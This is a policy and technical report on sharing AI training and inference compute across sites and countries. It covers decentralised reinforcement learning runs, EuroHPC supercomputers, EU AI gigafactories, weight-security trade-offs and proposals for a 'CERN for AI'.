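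### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning combines work that suits a grid with work that doesn't. One cycle has four steps:

1. A central cluster publishes the model's current weights.
2. Other sites download them and generate attempts at a set of tasks.
3. A program scores the attempts, and the sites send them to the cluster.
4. The cluster uses the scores to update the weights.

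In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks are independent of one another, so many sites can generate them while a single cluster handles all the exchange of gradients. But the sites need new weights repeatedly, because attempts from an outdated model are less useful for training.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' computers generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and the organisers trained the model on a cluster they trusted. Epoch AI reports that over 800 nodes took part and that this was the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to December 2025.

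In each round the volunteers made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach all of them. The cluster didn't have to wait for this transfer, because it accepted attempts made with weights up to two steps old. It took about 22 minutes to train on each round, and in the main run it was almost never idle.

Generating attempts used four to four and a half times as much computing as training. One reason is that the organisers discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts scored the same, because training relies on differences between the scores. Harder problems lead to more discarded attempts, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the computing to grow.

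The model improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so these results are weak evidence of what the method could achieve with a model that had been through less.

Since anyone could join, the organisers checked the work. A formula chose each volunteer's problems, which stopped people from picking easy ones. The volunteers' software also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers for every 32 tokens. A trusted machine could recompute these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer generated the text, and the check could detect a model running at lower precision. The check slowed generation by about 1 per cent. Evaluators could use it to confirm that ten national sites are running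 the same model.

### Smaller updates and older attempts

Newer systems send far less data. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1 per cent of a model's weights change in a typical step of reinforcement learning, because the steps are tiny and many changes disappear when the software rounds the weights to 16 bits. Sending only the changed weights cut the traffic for an 8-billion-parameter model 79-fold and still gave every site an exact copy. A full copy takes 128 seconds to send over a 1 Gbps link, longer than the 45 seconds or so that sites spend generating attempts. The changes alone would take under two seconds. With sites in up to four regions, training ran within 9 per cent of the speed of a single data centre.

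Those tests used models of up to 14 billion parameters, but Cursor has done much the same with a trillion-parameter model. A full copy of that model would be about two terabytes, but the changes from each step compress to a few gigabytes. The training cluster uploads these changes to ordinary cloud storage, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe download them without connecting directly to the trainer. Inference and environment services failed many times, sometimes completely, without stopping the training job. This is the best evidence so far that the arrangement works at large scale, though one company and its contractors controlled all the machines.

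Another method is to send a compressed gradient instead of weights and have each site repeat the update. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, applied this to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. With 1.6 per cent of the usual traffic, a small model solved 81.6 per cent of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2 per cent with full copies.

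A federation still has to decide how old an attempt can be. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned normally from attempts up to six steps old, but training broke down when they allowed eleven. Their formula for the generating capacity that keeps the central cluster busy is:

attempts needed per minute = κR ÷ (κT − B)

Here κ is the number of training steps between publications of new weights, R is the number of attempts each step uses, T is the length of a step in minutes, and B is the number of minutes needed to deliver the weights. Suppose a step takes 20 minutes and uses 4,000 attempts, and delivery takes 10 minutes. If the cluster publishes after every step, the sites must generate 400 attempts a minute. If it publishes after every five steps, they must generate only 222. Accepting older attempts nearly halves the number of GPUs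 the other sites need, but how old they can safely be probably varies between models and tasks.

A large share of the work could move to other sites. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, so about four-fifths of the GPUs were generating attempts. Still, developers with enough chips in one place tend to use them there. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally, on up to 512 GPUs according to *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*. In December 2026, MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* described reinforcement learning for a 3-trillion-parameter model at the scale of a 10,000-chip cluster.

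### Shared inference and small models in Europe

Researchers can already run inference on services that resemble a small grid. Argonne National Laboratory's service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users in about ten months. As a trial, its designers set it up to route requests between two of the laboratory's machines. It sends a request to a machine where the model is already running or queued or, if there is none, to one with free nodes. Other centres would have to adapt this routing method, because each reports the state of its machines differently.

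EGI's version, FedLLM, crosses national borders. *EGI's Path Towards an AI-ready Compute and Data Continuum for Research* (Andreozzi, 2026) lists three providers, Masaryk University in Czechia, SZTAKI in Hungary and CSIC in Spain, and describes the service as still "under incubation" in March 2026. A month later, EGI's *Artificial Intelligence* listed it as the only AI service available. Users log in through EGI's common identity system, and a gateway passes their requests to a model (EGI, *FedLLM*). The service offers only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. EGI gives no usage figures.

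National services suggest there would be plenty of demand. The Czech service has served more than 1,700 users and processed over 100 billion tokens. NHR@FAU, a university computing centre in Erlangen, never advertised its service, but it handles up to a million requests and two billion tokens a day (NHR@FAU, 2026).

The Czech service runs mainly on two machines that together cost about $1 million. Including the machines, electricity and staff, it costs about $33,300 a month. e-INFRA CZ calculates that a month's traffic would have cost $137,900 at the prices of a leading American model, but only $25,800 from Chinese companies that host the same open models. Czech rules restrict the use of models hosted in China, so the service calculates its saving from the American price. That estimate is generous, since researchers might have used the models much less at that price.

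Small training runs are just as easy to share among sites. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, companies and supercomputer centres, has released reference models for various languages that other researchers can use as baselines for their own methods. Each model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, a fiftieth of what INTELLECT-1 used. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) also describes models of the same size trained on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mixture of languages.

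These runs don't depend on each other's results while under way, so one supercomputer could train the Czech model while another trains the Finnish one. The consortium keeps copies of its datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum so that each team doesn't have to copy them again. It is also building software to run the same evaluations on different clusters. Experiments like these can show how best to train a large model, but they can't replace the large run. A year into the project, its coordinator still named computing for the final models as a significant challenge.

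### Trusting each site with secret weights

The hardest problem is keeping secret weights secure, which all the European services avoid by using open-weight models. If a closed model, whose weights are secret, were evaluated at ten sites, its developer would have to trust all ten, because anyone who controls a machine with the weights on it could copy them over the same fast link in the same 80 seconds. If each site independently had a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10 per cent with ten sites and 78 per cent with 150, roughly the number in the LHC grid.

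Sending smaller updates doesn't prevent model theft, because a site needs the whole model before it can apply them. A thief with one full copy and access to the updates would get every later version. Cursor accepts this risk with an outside company, Fireworks AI, which runs its inference. But Fireworks is a single partner under contract, and Cursor built its model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so a thief would gain only what Cursor had added.

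A federation could instead leave the weights with the developer and send it queries, or work only on open models.

| | Copy weights to the sites | Send queries to the developer | Use only open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could leak secret weights | Staff at any site | The developer's own staff | Nobody, as they are public |
| Who sees the test questions | The sites | The developer | The sites |
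| Whose GPUs do the work | The federation's | The developer's | The federation's |
| Interpretability research | Possible | Only with the developer's help | Possible |
| Closed models | Included | Included | Excluded |

Sending queries to the developer's model protects the weights best, but it requires the evaluators to trust the developer. A developer that sees the questions could train on them or answer with a model other than the one it sells. The INTELLECT-2 fingerprints wouldn't expose a substitution, because the checker needs a copy of the weights. Queries also make little use of the federation's GPUs, although its other processors could run the agents' environments.

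Theft has never been as serious a problem for collision data as it is for secret model weights. The experiments worry mainly about losing data, so every extra copy makes the data safer, whereas every extra copy of secret weights makes theft more likely. A stolen file of collisions is a tiny part of the whole and means little without the experiment's software and calibrations, while stolen weights are the complete product and work on any suitable machine. Physicists do keep new data private until they publish, but thousands of collaboration members can already read it, and a leak would endanger nobody.

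Signed software, like most of the grid's trust arrangements, protects sites from outside users. Kotevska and colleagues propose that publishers and reviewers sign each program, and that each site decide whose signatures to accept. A site then knows that a trusted reviewer has approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not stop the site's own administrators from copying a model's weights.

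Attestation addresses that risk more directly. A chip uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it's running, and the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the statement matches an approved version. If the chip also encrypts its memory, an ordinary administrator can't read the weights. Kotevska and colleagues recommend such measures for the most sensitive settings. The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the approved software has no flaws. The developer also has to consider an owner who can take the hardware apart, perhaps on a government's orders.

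Using fewer sites reduces all these risks, because a developer can inspect three sites and vet their staff much more thoroughly than it could 150. But most countries would no longer host the main machines, which would remove much of what made the grid attractive to its funders. Those countries could still run environments and score answers for a closed model hosted at one of the three sites, and do everything else at home with open models. The developer would still have some reason to worry, because a site that collects enough of the closed model's answers can use them to train an imitation.

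## How public programmes and proposals arrange AI compute

Europe already shares AI computers across borders, mainly by giving researchers time on separate machines. The table sorts public programmes by how closely their sites work together.

| Form | Public examples | What a team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled access | EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI Factories | Hours on one or more machines, each used on its own |
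| Common job system | The LHC grid, EGI's FedLLM | One entry point that sends each job or request to a site |
| Single run across sites | Trials such as SURF's, and the American nuclear-security laboratories' Chandler | One model trained at several sites |

EuroHPC's federation platform should bring its machines a little closer to a common job system.

### Who owns Europe's public machines

EuroHPC dates from 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, the participating states and three private members sit on its governing board, according to its head of strategy, Wood (2025). EuroHPC owns or co-owns each supercomputer, and a national centre called the hosting entity runs it. Several states can also pay for a machine together as a "hosting consortium", a term defined in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*.

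The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost. ENCCS (2021), Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, put this at half the time on the largest machines and about 35 per cent on the smaller ones, with the hosts keeping the rest. As on the grid, a country can spend its money at home, but it must give the EU's share of its machine's time to a European pool.

Researchers apply for computing time on EuroHPC systems through calls for proposals, and EuroHPC has the applications reviewed. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes the time as free of charge. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications and submit a final report.

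There is a second route for AI. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI Factories, which offer computing and free support around AI-optimised supercomputers, and 13 Antennas, which give other countries access to a partner's machine. The think tank interface recorded that the Commission added six Factories to the existing 13 in October 2025.

According to LUMI's website, companies get an answer within four working days if they request no more than 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 70 GPUs for a month. EuroHPC JU evaluates larger industrial requests twice a month.

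### Awards compared with pledges

LHC collaborations know each autumn roughly how much computing the funding agencies will provide from the following April, and they can expect a similar amount the year after. EuroHPC awards, by contrast, usually end within a year, and teams then have to compete again.

| | LHC grid | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| What a country commits | Processing, disk and tape for the coming year | Part of the cost of a machine |
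| Who can use it | The collider's experiments | Any eligible team that wins an award |
| How long a user can count on it | Year after year, with no legal guarantee | The length of the award |
| What happens if a country loses interest | The others look for a replacement | EuroHPC still owns its share of the machine |

Competition suits a programme with hundreds of unrelated users, because reviewers can turn down weak projects and nobody holds on to computing time they no longer need. Competition is awkward for a team building a series of models over several years. If the team loses the next round, its software, data and half-trained model may be on a machine it can't use.

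EuroHPC's capacity is more secure than the grid's because EuroHPC owns its machines. Spain's pledged share of LHC computing fell when its research budget fell, but a host can't easily reduce its share of a machine that EuroHPC has already bought.

### OpenEuroLLM's hours on four machines

EuroHPC has made one AI award that works more like a pledge. In December 2025 it gave the OpenEuroLLM consortium over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. OpenEuroLLM (2025) calls itself the first AI project to receive such "strategic access" at several centres. The hours cover the rest of the project, so the team doesn't have to reapply each year.

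Ten million GPU-hours would keep about 1,140 GPUs busy for a year. That is nearly four times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, although many of the ten million hours are on older, slower chips and the team needs some of the hours for experiments.

This is pooled access, since the award doesn't join the four machines. The team needs working software and a copy of the data on each. *Behind the scenes of training a European LLM*, on OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, describes how Thomas van Osch works from Amsterdam on supercomputers in several countries and "babysits" the training runs. He also worked on SURF's trial of a single training run across three machines.

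In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the summer and then a larger one. By December, its site featured Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters, and a run with 32 billion. The consortium had already warned that it would need more computing than the strategic award provided.

### A trillion-parameter model on one public machine

One public supercomputer can handle a much larger model than OpenEuroLLM's. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, November 2026) describes tests on JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, of a model with 952 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion were active for each token. One copy of the model took 384 GPUs, or 1.6 per cent of the machine.

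EUROPA, a consortium of the Italian company Domyn and two German Fraunhofer institutes, ran the tests, which measured training speed. The European Commission announced in June 2026 that EUROPA had won a competition to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA expects to release the model in 2027 with about 500 billion parameters, according to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*.

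At first each GPU processed only 90 tokens a second. JUPITER's designers built it for science in general, and the connections between its nodes are 36 times slower than the link between a GPU and the CPU beside it. The team reduced the traffic needed to update the weights, moved some intermediate results into CPU memory and freed about 15 gigabytes on each GPU. These and other changes raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second.

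DeepSeek averaged about 1,540 tokens a second per GPU when it pre-trained V3, on similar chips and with slightly more active parameters. A shared public machine can therefore come close to the speed of a company's own cluster. The table shows how long JUPITER would need to train EUROPA's test model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used:

| GPUs | At 90 tokens per second each | At 1,300 tokens per second each |
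|---|---|---|
| 384 (one copy) | 13.6 years | 343 days |
| 3,840 (ten copies) | 496 days | 34 days |
| 24,000 (the whole machine) | 79 days | 5.5 days |

These times are optimistic because extra copies add traffic, which would slow each GPU somewhat. Getting access to the GPUs is the bigger problem, because hundreds of projects share JUPITER and a run that used the whole machine would stop all the other projects' work.

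Each JUPITER node, with four GPUs, has 800 Gbps of network capacity, eight times what a whole site would have over a 100 Gbps link. The network was still a bottleneck in the tests until the team rewrote parts of the training software. Sites in different countries would therefore need to keep each copy of the model inside one machine, as DiLoCo does.

### Europe's machines added together

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, counts the AI chips in six EuroHPC machines. JUPITER, which has opened since then, has 6,000 nodes with four GPUs each, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *JUPITER and its AI Factory*. The last column of the table converts each total into the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100s, using the manufacturers' peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

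| Machine | Country | AI chips | Roughly equal to this many H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 13,824 | 4,400 |
| LUMI | Finland | 11,912 | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 | 4,500 |
| MeluXina, Karolina and Deucalion | Luxembourg, Czechia and Portugal | 1,504 | 500 |
| Total | | 55,720 | 38,000 |

The true total is somewhat higher. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* reports that the organisation has bought 12 machines, and TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports 14. The missing machines would have to be very large to change the comparison with the biggest private sites.

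In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. JUPITER, by comparison, draws 17 megawatts when running a standard speed test. A rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips needs about 130 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts could power about 520,000 chips. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. By this rough estimate, Colossus 2 has over 30 times the computing power of the seven European machines combined.

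Pooling everything would therefore fall well short of the frontier. At the speed EUROPA reached on JUPITER, each GPU performs about 256 trillion useful operations a second (6 × 32.8 billion parameters × 1,300 tokens). If all seven machines trained one model for 100 days with no loss from distance:

38,000 × 256 trillion × 8.64 million seconds = 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations

In 100 days, Europe's machines could supply about twice the computing that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If the largest training runs now use 5,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, they need about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 30 times what Europe's machines could supply in that time. Europe also couldn't devote all the machines to one run, because EuroHPC controls at most half of their time.

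A single award provides far less than that, but still enough to train a serious model. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of EUROPA's competition up to 2.5 per cent of its computing capacity for a year. That share of the total in the table is about 950 H100s, which could train the trillion-parameter test model on 39 trillion tokens. If EuroHPC counts only its own share of the machines, the figure is closer to 19 trillion, still more than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

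Domyn has already trained one small model, Domyn Edge, on Leonardo, a European public machine. It trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens and released it in October 2026. The run took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly two-thirds of the number volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

### The planned gigafactories

To catch up, the EU plans to build AI gigafactories, sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It invited bids for seven on 30 July 2026, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported. With chips like those in Colossus 2, one gigafactory would have the computing power of at least 250,000 H100s, more than six times the combined total for the seven supercomputers.

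Funding for the seven sites is still uncertain. The €10 billion on offer includes matching money from member states, and the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), though Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the €10 billion as EU funding. Only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain back plans for the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

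Stan (2026) reported in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* that construction should start in 2027 and that the Commission wants the seven gigafactories working by mid-2028. Together they might then have 700,000 chips or more. Colossus 2 may already have 520,000, so the largest private sites could still be far ahead of any single gigafactory in 2028.

The gigafactories would use a different bargain from EuroHPC's supercomputers. Private consortia would build and run them, and governments would pay part of the cost in return for computing time. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU published answers to governments' questions about the rules:

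- A state must commit to funding a site on its territory before the bidding starts, and must pay if that site wins.
- Its contribution is at least as large as EuroHPC's, up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment.
- It can pay at the start, or buy time in instalments over about five years.
- The EU and the state then receive a share of the site's computing for five years.

If computing is divided in the same proportions as the equipment cost, the public side would get about a third of each site, and the private owners would control the rest. Governments would then have about 240,000 chips across seven sites, but no more than about 34,000 at any one site of 100,000.

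These commitments are much firmer than grid pledges. A winning consortium must sign a legally binding agreement to complete every funded phase, and failure could bring penalties or end the contract. A state with a guaranteed share for five years could plan a series of models without having to win a new award each year. But the private owner may have promised the other two-thirds of the machine to customers, in which case the state couldn't take over the whole site for a large run.

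A gigafactory can have sites in several countries. Each government then pays only for the site on its own territory, and the private partners decide how to divide the work. States without a site can buy computing time at another country's site. The grid is funded in a similar way, but the gigafactory consortium would have a single contract to build and run the sites, and the grid's members have never had such a contract.

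### Canada joins

Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, a year after the programme had 36. According to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026), Canada gains access to the programme's supercomputers, AI computers and quantum machines, and its scientists can join European projects.

For a Canadian team, this means pooled access to machines across the Atlantic. Distance matters little because the team logs in remotely and can send a terabyte of data to Amsterdam in about 20 seconds over Canada's 400 Gbps research link, if the link isn't carrying other traffic. Canada has also been part of the LHC grid for two decades, so its institutions know how to share computers with Europe.

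New members bring users and money, but no chips until somebody buys them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by TechSpot, thinks cooperation between middle powers is an obvious first step, but says that while the United States builds gigawatt-scale clusters, "no amount of cooperation that doesn't result in massive buildouts will ...".

### What proposals for a "CERN for AI" say about compute

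CFG's reports describe a much more concentrated institution than EuroHPC. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues proposed buying 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 units, each with two AI chips, and putting them on one to five campuses with very fast links. Researchers would work together at a single "talent hub", which could be away from the computers.

The report estimates the cost over three years:

| Item | Cost |
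|---|---|
| GB200 units | €13 billion |
| Links between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

Juijn and colleagues meant the institution to match the leading companies by 2026. It would have needed 470 megawatts, half of what Colossus 2 had in September 2026. It would have had 400,000 chips, while Colossus 2 could power about 520,000. The gap in chips is smaller than the gap in power because Juijn and colleagues allowed less power per chip. The leading companies would also add more compute while the institution was being built.

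The report rejects spreading chips across all the participating countries. Chips have to exchange data quickly during training, and the report predicts that placing them far apart would waste an unacceptable amount of public money. It also criticises ALT-EDIC, in which 16 EU states share a budget of under €100 million for language models.

The five-campus limit comes partly from the size of a useful training run. With five campuses, each would have 40,000 GB200 units (80,000 chips), which Juijn and colleagues thought in 2024 was enough to train the largest models then in development. Each campus could therefore train its own model without the others. A campus of that size would now be much smaller than the largest data centres.

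*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting up the institution as a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty, which is also the legal basis for EuroHPC (EUR-Lex). The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution could fund itself partly by renting out computing capacity. Petropoulos and colleagues think the AI Factories help start-ups and academics but lack the scale and concentration needed for frontier models.

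Both reports use CERN as a model for pooling money and talent. The computing they describe is much more like the collider, a central facility that everyone pays for, than the LHC grid. Juijn and colleagues say CERN employs about 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists. However, most LHC physicists work for universities and laboratories in their own countries and use CERN's facilities, which makes CERN weaker evidence for bringing researchers together in one city.

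### One large site or several national ones

**Efficiency.** A single site avoids slow links, differing machines and duplicated night shifts. But Juijn and colleagues' objection to distance is now too broad, because it predates most tests of low-communication training. Google's tests, unlike SURF's small trial, suggest that a few large campuses could train one model well, though nobody has published a frontier-scale run on machines that several governments own. Duplicating operations would add little expense, since even doubling CFG's figure for other operations would raise the total by only about 3 per cent.

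The owner of a single site can stop all other work and give the whole machine to one run. EuroHPC can't do this because hosts control at least half of each supercomputer and many projects share the rest. Partners in a joint project would need a binding agreement to reserve their machines for the same months, since a government might want its machine back mid-run for a national emergency or for its own companies.

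**Security.** In CFG's 2024 report, Juijn and colleagues use a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. They want levels 3 to 4 for dangerous models, with central control over the model weights, full-time guards and integrity tests for staff. Every extra site that held the weights would need the same protections. They accept that level 5 may become necessary later, but a project that matched today's most advanced models would probably need it from the start.

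Governments can justify spending on AI compute to taxpayers more easily if the machines are at home, but much of the money would still go abroad. Chips and links account for €18 billion of CFG's €31.5 billion, and most of that would go to foreign suppliers wherever the machines stood. Buildings, energy and other operations come to €9 billion, or 29 per cent. Most of the researchers would be at the talent hub, so a country could host the computers and still get few of the best jobs. If members shared one large site instead, they could compensate those not hosting it with construction contracts and guaranteed computing time.

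A single 470-megawatt site needs a very strong grid connection, and few places have that much clean power to spare. Dividing the project equally among five sites would reduce the demand at each to 94 megawatts, still more than five times what JUPITER draws in its speed test. The sites could then be built wherever power is available soonest. But energy makes up only about 5 per cent of CFG's budget, so cheap electricity alone is a weak reason to move a campus, especially if the move delays construction or takes it far from good network links.

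If one country hosts all the compute, every member loses access when that country has a blackout, falls out with its partners or elects a government that opposes the project. A treaty can forbid the host to interfere, but the other members can't keep the machines running if it does. With the compute split equally among three host countries, each could switch off only a third of the capacity. The LHC grid lost one of its Russian Tier-1 centres in 2024 and kept running because it had other Tier-1s. An AI project would also need copies of the model weights at more than one site, which makes theft more likely. It could keep encrypted backups abroad and divide the keys among several members, so that no government could open the backups alone. That would protect the work already done, but members would still need compute elsewhere to continue training.

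These arguments are strongest against a hundred small national sites, which would be hard to secure and inefficient for training, and against a single enormous campus, which would give its host too much power. CFG's range of one to five campuses is a sensible compromise on technical grounds, but it would leave most European countries without a campus.

### A training campus with national sites

A central site would train the main model. Countries without a campus could host national sites, which would run evaluations, provide environments for testing agents, train small models and serve open models to researchers.

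Suppose ten countries each commit €3 billion, putting 70 per cent into a joint campus and spending the rest at home. CFG's budget comes to about €79,000 per chip, including three years of staff and running costs. At that rate, the campus could have about 267,000 chips and each country about 11,000 of its own. With chips like those in CFG's plan, every national site would be faster than JUPITER is now.

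The joint campus would have 30 per cent less computing than if all the money went there, but the loss to training would be smaller, because the project also needs computing to evaluate its models and run experiments. If national sites do this work, the campus can use more of its time for training. The prices are from 2024, so a new project should check what €79,000 buys today before promising 11,000 chips.

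CFG's security plan would partly allow this division. It keeps dangerous models and sensitive research in a secure tier and puts most other research, including interpretability, in a more open tier at levels 1 to 2, which national sites could run. Interpretability fits the open tier less well than the plan suggests, because researchers need a model's weights to study it. They could study models the institution had released at their home sites, but they would have to visit the secure campus, or log in under its rules, to study the most capable model.

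Reinforcement learning poses the same problem on a larger scale. Generating the model's attempts at tasks can take four-fifths of the GPUs. National sites could do this work for an open model, but the joint campus would have to do most of it for a secret one. In that case, the ten countries might want to put more than 70 per cent of their money into the campus.

The EU already has a weaker version of this arrangement. AI Factories host the large machines, and Antennas help people in other countries use them. A gigafactory may also have small branches in states that make only a limited contribution. These branches need enough equipment to do useful work on site, or those states will be paying for little more than help with using a machine in another country.

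The members would also have to agree on who uses the campus between major training runs. One model is the gigafactory rules, under which each government receives a fixed share of computing time for five years and decides how to use it. A joint AI project could add a clause letting it borrow back every member's share for an agreed number of weeks each year, with enough notice for national teams to finish their own runs first.
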